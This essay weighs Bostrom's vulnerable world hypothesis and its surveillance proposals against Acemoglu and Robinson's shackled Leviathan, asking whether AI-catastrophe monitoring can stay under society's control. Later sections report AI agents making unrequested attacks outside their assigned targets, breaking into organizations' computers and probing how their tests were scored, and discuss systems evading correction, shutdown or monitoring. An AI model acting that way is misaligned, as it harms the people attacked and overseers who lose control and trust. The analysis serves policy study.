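# The vulnerable world hypothesis and the shackled Leviathan: can monitoring against AI catastrophe stay under society's control?

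## Two arguments about how much power a state should have

The vulnerable world hypothesis and the shackled Leviathan are two ideas about how much power a state should have. Both address an old problem in political thought. People need a state to protect them from one another, but they also need protection from any state strong enough to do so. Thomas Hobbes, writing during the English Civil War, argued that people without a common power over them live in a war of every man against every man, and that any government able to end that war is worth obeying, however it came to rule. A generation later, John Locke agreed that there is no freedom without law, but he denied that rulers may do as they like with their subjects' lives, liberty and possessions.

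The vulnerable world hypothesis and the shackled Leviathan both date from 2019, but they start from opposite concerns. A philosopher proposed the first because he was worried about what a few people, or a few governments, might do with future inventions. The second comes from two social scientists who had studied a few thousand years of states and wanted to know why so few people in history have been free.

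### What Bostrom asked

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019), Nick Bostrom asks what would follow if a future invention were so destructive that civilization could not survive it under the kind of government the world has now. For example, home biology kits might let anyone with basic training kill millions of people, a new weapon might give a decisive advantage to whichever country strikes first, or a profitable process might do enormous damage worldwide and be very hard to regulate.

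Bostrom concludes that the world would need two things it lacks to withstand such inventions in general, and not just one at a time. The first is far more preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop a gravely illegal act before it happens. The second is an authority that could make states cooperate even when their vital interests conflict. For inventions that put mass destruction within anybody's reach, he writes of "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" and adds that in some cases the surveillance would have to exist before the invention does.

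Bostrom presents this as one more consideration to weigh, not as a plea for mass surveillance. He thinks it had played little part in recent debates about government surveillance and international institutions. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. How much weight the consideration deserves depends roughly on how probable the hypothesis is.

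Bostrom also names some dangers of giving states more power. Better tools of social control could help a despotic regime protect itself from rebellion, or help an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. A world government that fell to a pernicious ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Bostrom says little more about these dangers because he takes them to be familiar, and he warns readers not to infer from his brevity that he thinks they are minor. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. The paper deliberately develops only the case for greater state power, so readers will need other sources for a full account of the dangers.

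### What Acemoglu and Robinson asked

Much of that other half is in *The Narrow Corridor* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2019), a book about how and why human societies have achieved liberty or failed to. Daron Acemoglu is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and James Robinson is a political scientist and economist at the University of Chicago. Both received the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, in part for this line of research (Songhori, 2026, *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*).

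Acemoglu and Robinson begin their first chapter with three forecasts of how history will end. Francis Fukuyama predicted in 1989 that all countries would converge on the political and economic institutions of the United States. Robert Kaplan, in 1994, saw lawlessness spreading outward from West Africa. Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that advances in artificial intelligence were bringing on "digital dictatorships", whose governments could monitor and even dictate how people communicate and think. Acemoglu and Robinson don't expect any of these to become the fate of every country. They expect countries to keep differing, because the balance of power between state and society varies from place to place and tends to reinforce itself.

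Acemoglu and Robinson take their definition of liberty from Locke. People have it when they can run their own lives and use what they own by their own judgement, without needing anyone's permission and without "depending upon the will of any other man". They illustrate the last condition, which is the most demanding, with Lagos in the 1990s, where gangs called "area boys" extorted money from businessmen and sometimes murdered them. A resident whom the gangs left alone one day still had to worry about the next and be careful what he said about them, so on this definition he was unfree even on days when nothing happened to him. The same applies to a government. If officials could ruin a person whenever they chose, that person depends on their will and is little freer because they have so far chosen not to.

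Acemoglu and Robinson call the problem of controlling a state's power the "Gilgamesh problem", after the king of Uruk in the Sumerian epic. Gilgamesh built a splendid city and then terrorized its people. When they complained to the gods, the gods created Enkidu, a double as strong as Gilgamesh, to restrain him. The two fought once, became friends, and went off together to kill monsters. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that a powerful body set up to restrain another may simply join forces with it. They argue that constitutions and checks and balances are worth little unless ordinary people are organized and alert enough to insist on them. James Madison, one of the framers of the United States Constitution, had described the difficulty in two steps: first "enable the government to control the governed", then "oblige it to control itself". Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that a government will control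 itself unless its society makes it.

### Absent, despotic and shackled Leviathans

Much of the book's argument depends on state capacity, a state's ability to do what it sets out to do, whether that is enforcing law, gathering information, raising revenue or providing services. This requires, above all, officials who are present where the work is and have the means and motivation to do it.

A state can use its administrative capacity for any purpose, including persecution. In 1938 the Nazi government wanted to expel the Jews of newly annexed Austria, but paperwork was delaying the expulsions. Adolf Eichmann made the process more efficient by bringing the finance ministry, the tax office, the police and the Jewish community's leaders together in one assembly line of counters. Within eight months, 45,000 people had left the country.

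Information is the part of state capacity that matters most for monitoring, and some societies have refused to let the state have it. Lebanon last held a census in 1932. Its religious communities divided state offices among themselves according to that count, and none has wanted a new one since, because each fears what a well-informed state could do if a rival community captured it. This caution has harmed them. When the country's main landfill closed in July 2015, the government had no alternative ready, and rubbish piled up in Beirut.

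Hobbes named the state after the Leviathan, the sea monster in the Book of Job. Acemoglu and Robinson keep the name but distinguish three kinds of Leviathan.

An absent Leviathan is a state too weak to keep order. Acemoglu and Robinson's example is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where people joke that all six of the country's constitutions have had the same Article 15, *Débrouillez-vous* ("fend for yourself"). Courts, roads and clinics barely function in most of the country, and the war of 1998 to 2003 killed perhaps five million people. The Congo fits Hobbes's view that people without a state fight, but Acemoglu and Robinson think he was wrong to suppose that they always do. Many stateless societies have kept the peace through custom, but this required rigid rules that bound women, debtors and dependants to the will of others, so even peaceful stateless societies had little liberty.

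A despotic Leviathan is a strong state that society cannot control. Acemoglu and Robinson define it by ordinary people's lack of say in how the state uses its power, and treat repression as a symptom. Their example, which draws on Yang Jisheng's history of the famine, is the commune of Huaidian in central China during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialize the country, which caused the famine. Huaidian's autumn harvest in 1959 was 5.955 million kilos of grain, which was not unusually low, but the Communist Party had decided to collect 6 million and took everything. Between September 1959 and June 1960, 12,134 people died, a third of the commune, most of them from hunger. When Zhang Fuhong, a party official in the same county, tried to do something about the famine, his comrades beat him to death. The state had ample capacity to count the grain and take it away, and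 nobody outside the state could stop it.

A shackled Leviathan is a strong state that society can control. The main example here is American. In April 1892, during a conflict between ranchers and homesteaders in Wyoming, a special train left Cheyenne carrying twenty-five hired gunmen from Texas and twenty-four local men. The group had a list of seventy people to kill. Lawmen from the town of Buffalo surrounded them at a ranch, and after three days the cavalry arrived and arrested all of them. Wyoming's homicide rate is now about 1.9 per 100,000 people a year, compared with 83 in California during the gold rush.

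This story alone shows only that the state was strong, since a despot could also have sent cavalry. The rest of the account describes the shackles: voters remove presidents and legislators, officials face review, and citizens "complain, demonstrate, and even rise up" when the government goes too far. Acemoglu and Robinson write that the state refrains "for the most part" from using its soldiers and its information against its citizens, but that its power has grown in unmonitored and unaccountable ways in some areas, including national security. This exception is a problem for anyone who hopes to entrust a shackled state with preventing catastrophes, because that work would probably fall under national security.

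The "narrow corridor" of the title is the range of balances between state and society in which both can grow stronger and liberty can last. Acemoglu and Robinson drew it as a sketch, with society's power on one axis and the state's on the other, and did not try to measure where each country stands. Songhori tried to do so by having four large language models score twelve countries decade by decade up to 2020. In the results, China and Iran were despotic, Britain, France, the United States and India were inside the corridor, and the Congo and Somalia had weak states for all or nearly all of the period. This mostly matches the book, but it is weak confirmation. Songhori checked the scores against an expert index that the models had almost certainly seen in training, yet for most countries the scores and the index showed almost no relation in how state power changed from one decade to the next.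 This is partly because the index covered only a state's control of its territory, which is much narrower than its capacity. The three Leviathans are useful as types, but they can't be expected to show exactly how much surveillance would tip a given country from one into another.

### What an AI catastrophe would be

Bostrom wrote about inventions in general and mentioned AI as one of several examples, but it has since become the one that many people worry about most. An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems cause, or help people cause, death or ruin across whole regions or the world. People fear it could happen in three broad ways.

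A few people might misuse AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the examples of bioterrorism and the deliberate release of powerful AI systems that nobody controls. The fear is that AI could give a small group, or one person, skills that until now only a large organization could bring together, and so let them do what used to take a government.

Two powerful actors, such as states or companies, might race ahead with a dangerous system even if both would prefer to go slowly, because each expects the other to get there first. The race could also end in an attack. Bostrom includes AI among the technologies that might one day make it safe to strike first, and a country that believes its rival will soon be able to do so has a strong reason to act first.

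Or people might lose control of the AI systems themselves, even if nobody intends any harm. A system that pursues an aim its makers did not mean to give it could do damage if it is capable enough to get around their attempts to correct it or switch it off.

The three risks can occur together, since developers in a hurry are more likely to build something they cannot control. But a government would have to watch different people or things for each. Misuse could come from almost anyone with access to a capable system. A race involves a handful of states and companies, some beyond any one government's reach. Loss of control would start with the AI systems and the people who run them.

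The same *Overview* describes how answering these three cases with a stronger state might go wrong. To guard against misuse, governments might turn to intense surveillance and keep advanced AI in the hands of a trusted minority. This could easily become an overcorrection and lead to a totalitarian regime that the power of AI makes very hard to remove.

Neither of the two works from 2019 settles what to do about this. Bostrom leaves the dangers of a powerful state for others to weigh. Acemoglu and Robinson expect the state to need new powers as the world changes, partly because of complex security threats, but they accept this growth only if society finds new ways to keep the state shackled. They offer no assurance that it always can. Together, the two arguments raise the question of whether a society could still control a state strong enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

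## How Bostrom's argument leads to preventive policing

Bostrom arrives at surveillance by a process of elimination. He describes a kind of invention that civilization could not survive under its present governments, considers the possible defences, and finds that most would stop some such inventions but not others. Two defences remain, one of which is preventive policing.

### The urn and the easy bomb

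Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, either invariably or by default. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees no sign that people have been especially careful about what they draw. People also cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent things.

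Bostrom admits that the urn metaphor is crude. Researchers often have some idea of where their work is heading, so he suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a hint of their colour. Some inventions also lead to others, as if elastic bands joined the balls. Many people are reaching into the urn, competing for money and credit.

Bostrom's main example is an altered history he calls "easy nukes". In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if making a bomb had only required sending an electric current through a piece of metal between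 two sheets of glass.

Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government that believed him could have closed every physics department in the country, but the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. Scientists abroad would also have made the discovery themselves. The government could have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but both were far too common. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, people abandon the rest, and the state enforces a ban on glass and electricity with informants, police raids and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one.

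The example shows that the world's safety in 1933 depended on a fact of physics that Szilard did not yet know. It is not evidence that a black ball is still in the urn.

### The hypothesis and its terms

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, the hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". A vulnerable world could therefore still escape devastation if it left that condition in time.

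The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for the way the world is governed now, and he defines it by three features:

- Preventive policing is limited. No state can watch people and step in reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. Well-run states try to prevent murder, for example, and people still commit it.
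- Global governance is limited. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and governments act largely for money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts longer than a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, and is more than double the share of the world's population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression would fall far short of the economic threshold, since estimates put the loss of world output at no more than 15 per cent, and most of it had returned a few years later.

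Bostrom sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He presumes that even people who are very suspicious of government surveillance would accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent occasional region-wide destruction. Most of the rest of his argument is about whether it is truly necessary or whether less drastic measures would be enough.

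### Four types of vulnerability

He sorts vulnerabilities by how the destruction would come about.

In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The standard example is "easy nukes", where hundreds of people acting separately could each destroy a city and together ruin civilization. If a technology does more damage per use, it can be harder to use and still create a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom imagines a case where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after one release, he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

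In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have the ability and an incentive to cause devastation. Bostrom's example, "safe first strike", is a more dangerous version of the Cold War. From the mid-1960s, each superpower could expect retaliation if it attacked, largely because missile submarines were hard to find. If the submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have suffered fairly little damage. Each side's fear of the other might then have been enough to start a war that neither wanted.

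In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation. For example, if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving and farming might have led to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of the 3 or so that forecasters now expect.

Type-0 covers accidents in which even perfectly coordinated people would use a technology with a hidden risk, because they wrongly think it safe enough. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that turns the planet into "strange matter". Physicists consider this vanishingly unlikely, but they have made large mistakes before. The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, because physicists had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing. In 1942, Edward Teller had worried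 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it would not. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation rather than the atmospheric one.

Close surveillance of individuals is central only to Type-1. With Type-2b, a government can usually fine polluters after the fact, and it does not matter much if a few get away with it. With Type-2a, the danger comes from governments themselves, and stronger control at home might increase it. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

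### Ruling out the alternatives

Bostrom rejects the simplest way to avoid a black ball, which is to stop drawing from the urn. That would require ending nearly all inventive work everywhere, which is unrealistic, and the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. For instance, he would discourage research into separating uranium isotopes by laser, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs being easier to build. This policy can delay the danger, but it is not a lasting solution to a weapon against which defence stays much harder than attack.

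Changing people's motives could help a good deal with Type-2a vulnerabilities, where only a few governments have to become more peaceful. Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario would be far less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing motives would help less with Type-2b. Bostrom imagines a harmful practice that saves each person who adopts it some fraction of their income, and guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. If a large increase in altruism raised that threshold to 2 per cent, it would prevent disaster only where the saving fell between the old threshold and the new one.

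For Type-1 it does least. Bostrom claims that halving the apocalyptic residual would plausibly cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He does not print the calculation, but his assumptions are enough to reconstruct it. Nobody knows how destructive a future technology would be in one person's hands, so nobody knows how many people would have to use it to devastate civilization. It might take one, ten or a thousand. He suggests treating each power of ten as about equally likely. If there are N people in the residual, they can devastate civilization when the number needed is anywhere from 1 to N. Halving the residual makes a difference only when the number needed is between N/2 and N. Measured in powers of ten, that gap is always log10(2), or about 0.3, so:

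share of Type-1 risk removed = log10(2) / log10(N) ≈ 0.3 / log10(N)

If the residual contains a thousand people, the number needed to cause a catastrophe could range from one to a thousand, which spans three powers of ten. Halving the residual removes 0.3 of those three, or 10 per cent of the risk. With a million people, the range spans six powers of ten, and halving the residual removes 5 per cent. These results assume that every power of ten is equally likely. Halving the residual would help much more if most dangerous technologies required nearly everyone in it, but Bostrom gives no reason to expect that, and one person could cause a catastrophe by releasing a bad enough pathogen.

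He then considers narrower measures. Secrecy fails because others can rediscover the secret. Restricting materials works for enriched uranium but would not for glass and batteries. Deterrence fails against people who would act even if certain to be caught. Extra caution by one developer does little good if the next one is careless.

None of these measures is a general solution, but Bostrom thinks that most of them would work against some black balls, and he recommends starting with partial measures where the danger looks greatest. In biology, for example, governments could check the backgrounds of laboratory staff, make suppliers verify who their customers are, and limit DNA synthesis to a few closely watched companies so that nobody else needs a machine. But he warns that such measures cover only some of the possibilities and may protect only temporarily. The case for monitoring everyone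 depends on wanting protection against technologies that nobody has thought of yet, so someone who is content to deal with known dangers one at a time can accept all his reasoning so far without wanting such monitoring.

Bostrom sees only two remaining options for such general protection, preventive policing and strong global governance, and he thinks the world would need both. Strong global governance would handle Type-2a vulnerabilities. It would also be needed to deal with any country that declined to police its own people, because a pathogen made in one country could kill billions in others. He compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if the refusing state were otherwise admirably governed. The hypothesis doesn't require the global authority to be democratic, and a single superpower able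 to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

### How reliable the policing would have to be

Preventive policing tries to stop people before they act, without trying to change their motives. An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how well it would have to work. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If the figure were exactly one in a million, a world of 8 billion people would contain 8,000 such people. Suppose all 8,000 set out to use a new weapon as soon as it appeared.

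If the police stopped 99 per cent of the 8,000 plotters, 80 would get through. Eighty ruined cities would be worse than anything in history, though perhaps still short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. If each plotter had a pathogen that could kill billions, stopping the other 7,920 would have achieved nothing. On the powers-of-ten assumption, this level of policing would remove about half of the Type-1 risk, whereas halving the same residual would remove 8 per cent.

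If the police stopped 99.99 per cent of plotters, on average about one would get through. That would be good enough against weapons that only destroy a city, but not against a weapon that needs to be used only once. If each plotter independently had one chance in 10,000 of slipping past, the chance that at least one did would be about 55 per cent. Bostrom therefore asks for "extremely high reliability", which no police force has ever come near.

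A system that watched everyone would also raise false alarms. Suppose it assessed everybody once a day and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 each year. That would be remarkably accurate, with only one such mistake in more than three and a half million assessments. But it would still flag 800,000 innocent people a year, or 100 for each of the 8,000 plotters.

Bostrom writes that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably give strong support to a policy that meant locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. But the example reaches that ratio only because all the plotters act in the same year. If a tenth of them acted each year, the police would lock up 1,000 innocent people for each plotter. Once the police had caught the first wave, plotters would become rarer while false alarms continued at 800,000 a year, so the ratio would get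 worse the longer the system worked.

A false alarm need not lead to prison. Bostrom mentions milder responses, such as keeping people under weak suspicion away from the equipment they would need to cause a catastrophe, or making only the people on a list of heightened concern wear a monitoring device. These responses do less harm to innocent people, but the state still has to watch everyone to decide who goes on the list.

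### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates intensive surveillance with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station". The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. Encryption would not keep a wearer's messages private, since the cameras could see the keyboard and the screen.

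Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of uses such a system could have. As safeguards, software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, a panel of randomly chosen citizens decides which suspicious recordings reach the authorities.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the system cost about $140 per person per year. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a world population of 8.2 billion, so the system would cost about $1.15 trillion a year. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output for 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, which puts the cost at 0.91 per cent of output. At purchasing power parity, which allows for lower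 prices in poorer countries, output is $222.8 trillion and the share is 0.52 per cent. In 2019 the cost would have been under 1 per cent only at purchasing power parity. At market rates, 1 per cent of that year's output would have paid for tags for 6.3 billion people, fewer than were alive.

The $140 is Bostrom's supposition about what falling costs might make possible, and he does not break it down. It comes to 38 cents a day for the device, data transmission and storage, software, the officers and their supervisors. He adds that at this price the system would probably pay for itself through ordinary law enforcement, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

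Bostrom sees two ways a society might come to accept full surveillance. People might adopt one convenience after another until it was only a small step away. Or a disaster might frighten governments into building it quickly. If a danger gave no such clear warning, governments might never find the will to act.

### Why the system would have to exist in advance

Bostrom thinks that if a government waits until a particular black ball comes into view before building a system of this kind, it might be too late. He asks the reader to imagine that a leading laboratory published a paper last week, and that a popular blogger is now uploading a post explaining how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. The warning time could be hours or days, while a system like the Panopticon would take many years to build and make reliable.

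International agreement would be even slower. Throughout the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them at any time, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. One unwilling country can delay a treaty for years, and by the time it agrees, another may have changed its mind.

Bostrom's answer is to build the system early and keep it on standby, using its powers far below their full extent. The world would then have the capacity for preventive policing, which would remove one part of the default condition. But it is doubtful that such a system could stay mostly idle. Nobody could know that it would stop 9,999 plotters in 10,000 without testing it on real people, and its software would need recordings of ordinary life to learn to tell plotters from hobbyists.

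Bostrom admits that even a surveillance system kept on standby carries a risk. He quotes Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. The police might scrupulously respect the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would still be there if panicked or malicious people came to power. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would only have to turn the key. He writes that building such a system means running that risk, even if the builders never intend anyone to turn the key.

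Bostrom thinks good design could reduce the risk. Under "structured transparency", for instance, several independent parties must consent before the system can operate, and each official learns only what the task requires. He leaves open how likely this is to work in practice. The builders' intentions might be subverted along the way, flaws might show up only after years of normal use, and countries without the same democratic safeguards might copy even a system that worked perfectly.

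Bostrom also argues that a well-meant surveillance project might make totalitarianism less likely, because a society that built a careful system in calm times would not need to rush to build a worse one in a panic. This may be true, but it assumes that the careful system would survive the crisis. A frightened government could instead take it over and remove the safeguards, gaining within days a system that would otherwise have taken years to build. Bostrom does not estimate which outcome is more likely. His argument does not depend on the answer, because he adds that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return for protection against Type-1 threats.

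### The limits of the claim

Summaries of Bostrom's argument tend to overstate it. *Big Brother*, Futurism's report on a talk he gave in Vancouver, describes him as arguing that mass government surveillance "will be necessary" to stop an invention from destroying humanity. His paper leaves the hypothesis open and offers it as one consideration among several. In the paper, surveillance is necessary only if the hypothesis is true, and even then only for general protection against whatever technologies the urn may contain.

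The argument also covers very little of what a police force might want to do. The hypothesis supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and Bostrom adds that the country's most powerful groups must condemn them too. This includes mass murder but not tax evasion, drug use or political dissent, so monitoring people for these would need another argument.

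Nothing in the design of Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" limits it to catching people who build weapons. To find the one person in a million who is assembling a weapon, it has to record everyone through wearable cameras, at home, at work, with friends and at political meetings. A government could use the same cameras to find out who attended those meetings.

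## Whether AI makes the world vulnerable in this sense

AI could create more than one of Bostrom's types of vulnerability. The type matters a great deal for surveillance, because only Type-1 gives a government much reason to watch individuals.

### Misuse, races and loss of control

Misuse of AI by small groups is a Type-1 vulnerability if enough people could do it and the harm would reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The AI system might only supply skills that the group lacks, rather than serve as the weapon. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues that as people understand the world better, ordinary individuals gain more power to do both good and harm. He thinks superintelligence, meaning a system far better than an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks, may speed up this process, so that a small group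 could cause a catastrophe sooner.

A race between AI developers belongs to Type-2a, and Bostrom mentions this case in a footnote. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. No developer wants a disaster, but each gains from going ahead while everyone else shares the risk. Bostrom also notes that AI, together with drones and better remote sensing, is starting to undermine nuclear deterrence, above all for states with small arsenals. This is also Type-2a, because it makes a first strike more tempting.

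Making every citizen wear a camera would do little about either danger, because the people building the systems are few and mostly known, and their own governments may be urging them on. An agreement between the rivals would help, with inspectors to check that both sides keep it. Bostrom acknowledges that better domestic surveillance could make such agreements easier to verify, though it might also worsen the rivalry.

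Loss of control over AI fits Bostrom's Type-0, the unforeseen accident, only if the developers would have gone ahead even if they had been able to coordinate. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first. Bostrom classes this case as Type-2a, although igniting the atmosphere would have been an accident.

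Most loss-of-control scenarios resemble that story. People have warned about the danger for years, so a developer who accepts it because a rival would otherwise get ahead is in the physicists' position. A danger would be Type-0 only if careful, unhurried developers had looked for it and missed it. More caution would help there, if every developer exercised it.

Nielsen thinks people make too much of the difference between misuse and loss of control. An obedient system could do enormous damage in the hands of a doomsday cult, so he asks how much power a system gives its user or itself. This is a good way to judge the size of the danger. It is less helpful in deciding what to do about it, because a government would have to find the cult to prevent misuse, but look at the system and its makers to prevent loss of control.

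### What AI can do for an attacker

A Type-1 vulnerability seems most likely in biology, since a pathogen spreads by itself after one release. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted practical laboratory work, some of them with help from mid-2025 AI models. On the trial's main measure, the novices who had AI help did not differ significantly from those who didn't.

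This is only slightly reassuring, because a trial of this size can miss a fairly large effect. If the researchers had split the novices evenly and AI had doubled the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, the trial would still have been more likely than not to find no significant difference. The models are also more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with their successors.

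Doubling the success rate might not matter much, however. Under Bostrom's powers-of-ten assumption, raising the number of capable plotters from 1,000 to 2,000 increases the Type-1 risk by only a tenth, for the same reason that halving the apocalyptic residual barely reduces it. Raising the number from 10 to 1,000 would triple the risk. The risk depends most on whether AI turns a rare skill into a common one, and a trial with novices is a sensible way to test that.

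Developers' own assessments mostly concern people who already have some skill and money. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic, which was assessing its own product, nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Help for a well-resourced group is alarming, but it does not amount to a Type-1 vulnerability unless such groups are common or one of them could devastate civilization alone.

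The evidence on computer attacks is stronger. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version in simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent.

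These results show that models are becoming better at breaking into computers and sometimes do so without being asked. They don't show that anyone could use a model to kill 15 per cent of humanity or halve the world economy for a decade. To do that, an attacker would probably have to disable several things that everyone depends on, and keep them disabled. Nielsen lists the electricity grid, banking, supply chains and the control of nuclear weapons among the things that might fail. The evidence so far is consistent with AI making some attacks easier, but it doesn't settle whether a Type-1 vulnerability is near.

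### Whether an AI agent can belong to the apocalyptic residual

In 2026, developers disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the computers of real organizations without authorization. Some of these attacks began as security tests. If agents can attack people on their own initiative, they may belong among the actors whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual.

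By his definition they probably don't, since he was describing the extremes of a "recognizably human" range of motives. The evidence from 2026 also suggests a more mundane motive than destroying civilization. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated one of the attacks and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored.

Yet an AI agent could share the trait of the apocalyptic residual that matters most to Bostrom's argument, which is that prison and other punishments do not deter it. An agent that pursues a harmless goal by destructive means can also do as much damage as one that intends to destroy.

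The comparison does not hold for the number of dangerous actors. Bostrom expects some people to want destruction because human characters vary so much that, among billions of people, somebody will be willing to do almost anything. Copies of one AI model don't vary this way. If the model has a dangerous tendency, a million copies may all have it, and if it doesn't, perhaps none will. Monitoring that stops 99.99 per cent of human plotters can be expected to miss only a few, but a trick that gets one AI agent past it may work for all of that agent's copies.

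A fault shared by every copy of an agent makes it harder to contain the agents by catching them one at a time, but a developer who finds the fault can correct it in every copy it controls. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that Type-0 can be seen as Type-1 with no ill-intentioned actors, which describes a runaway agent fairly well. To prevent such a case, a government would watch the machines on which agents run and the companies that train them. It would have little reason to watch the general public, except for people who might set an agent loose on purpose, and those people belong to the human residual.

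### Hanson's doubt that destruction is getting easier

All of this assumes that small groups are gaining destructive power. The economist Robin Hanson doubts this in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). Many people in the technology industry say that guns, germs, poisons and hacking let small groups do ever more harm, but Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago.

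Hanson also cites Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index climbed faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who says the world is visibly becoming more vulnerable. It is weaker against Bostrom, whose hypothesis concerns inventions nobody has made yet. In his "easy nukes" story, a chart of what one person could destroy would have looked flat until the week of the discovery. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, said the atomic bomb would never go off.

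Nielsen also asks what makes nuclear weapons hard to get. Bomb-makers need material that is very hard to produce, such as plutonium, and, as Sandberg says of heavy weapons generally, a large team. Energy is not the obstacle. Nielsen estimates that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 at five cents per kilowatt-hour. An American B83 bomb cost only about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars, including development but not the cost of keeping it in service. AI might one day replace much of a bomb-making team's expertise, in which case Sandberg's flat trend would be a poor guide to the future, but bomb-makers would still need the material.

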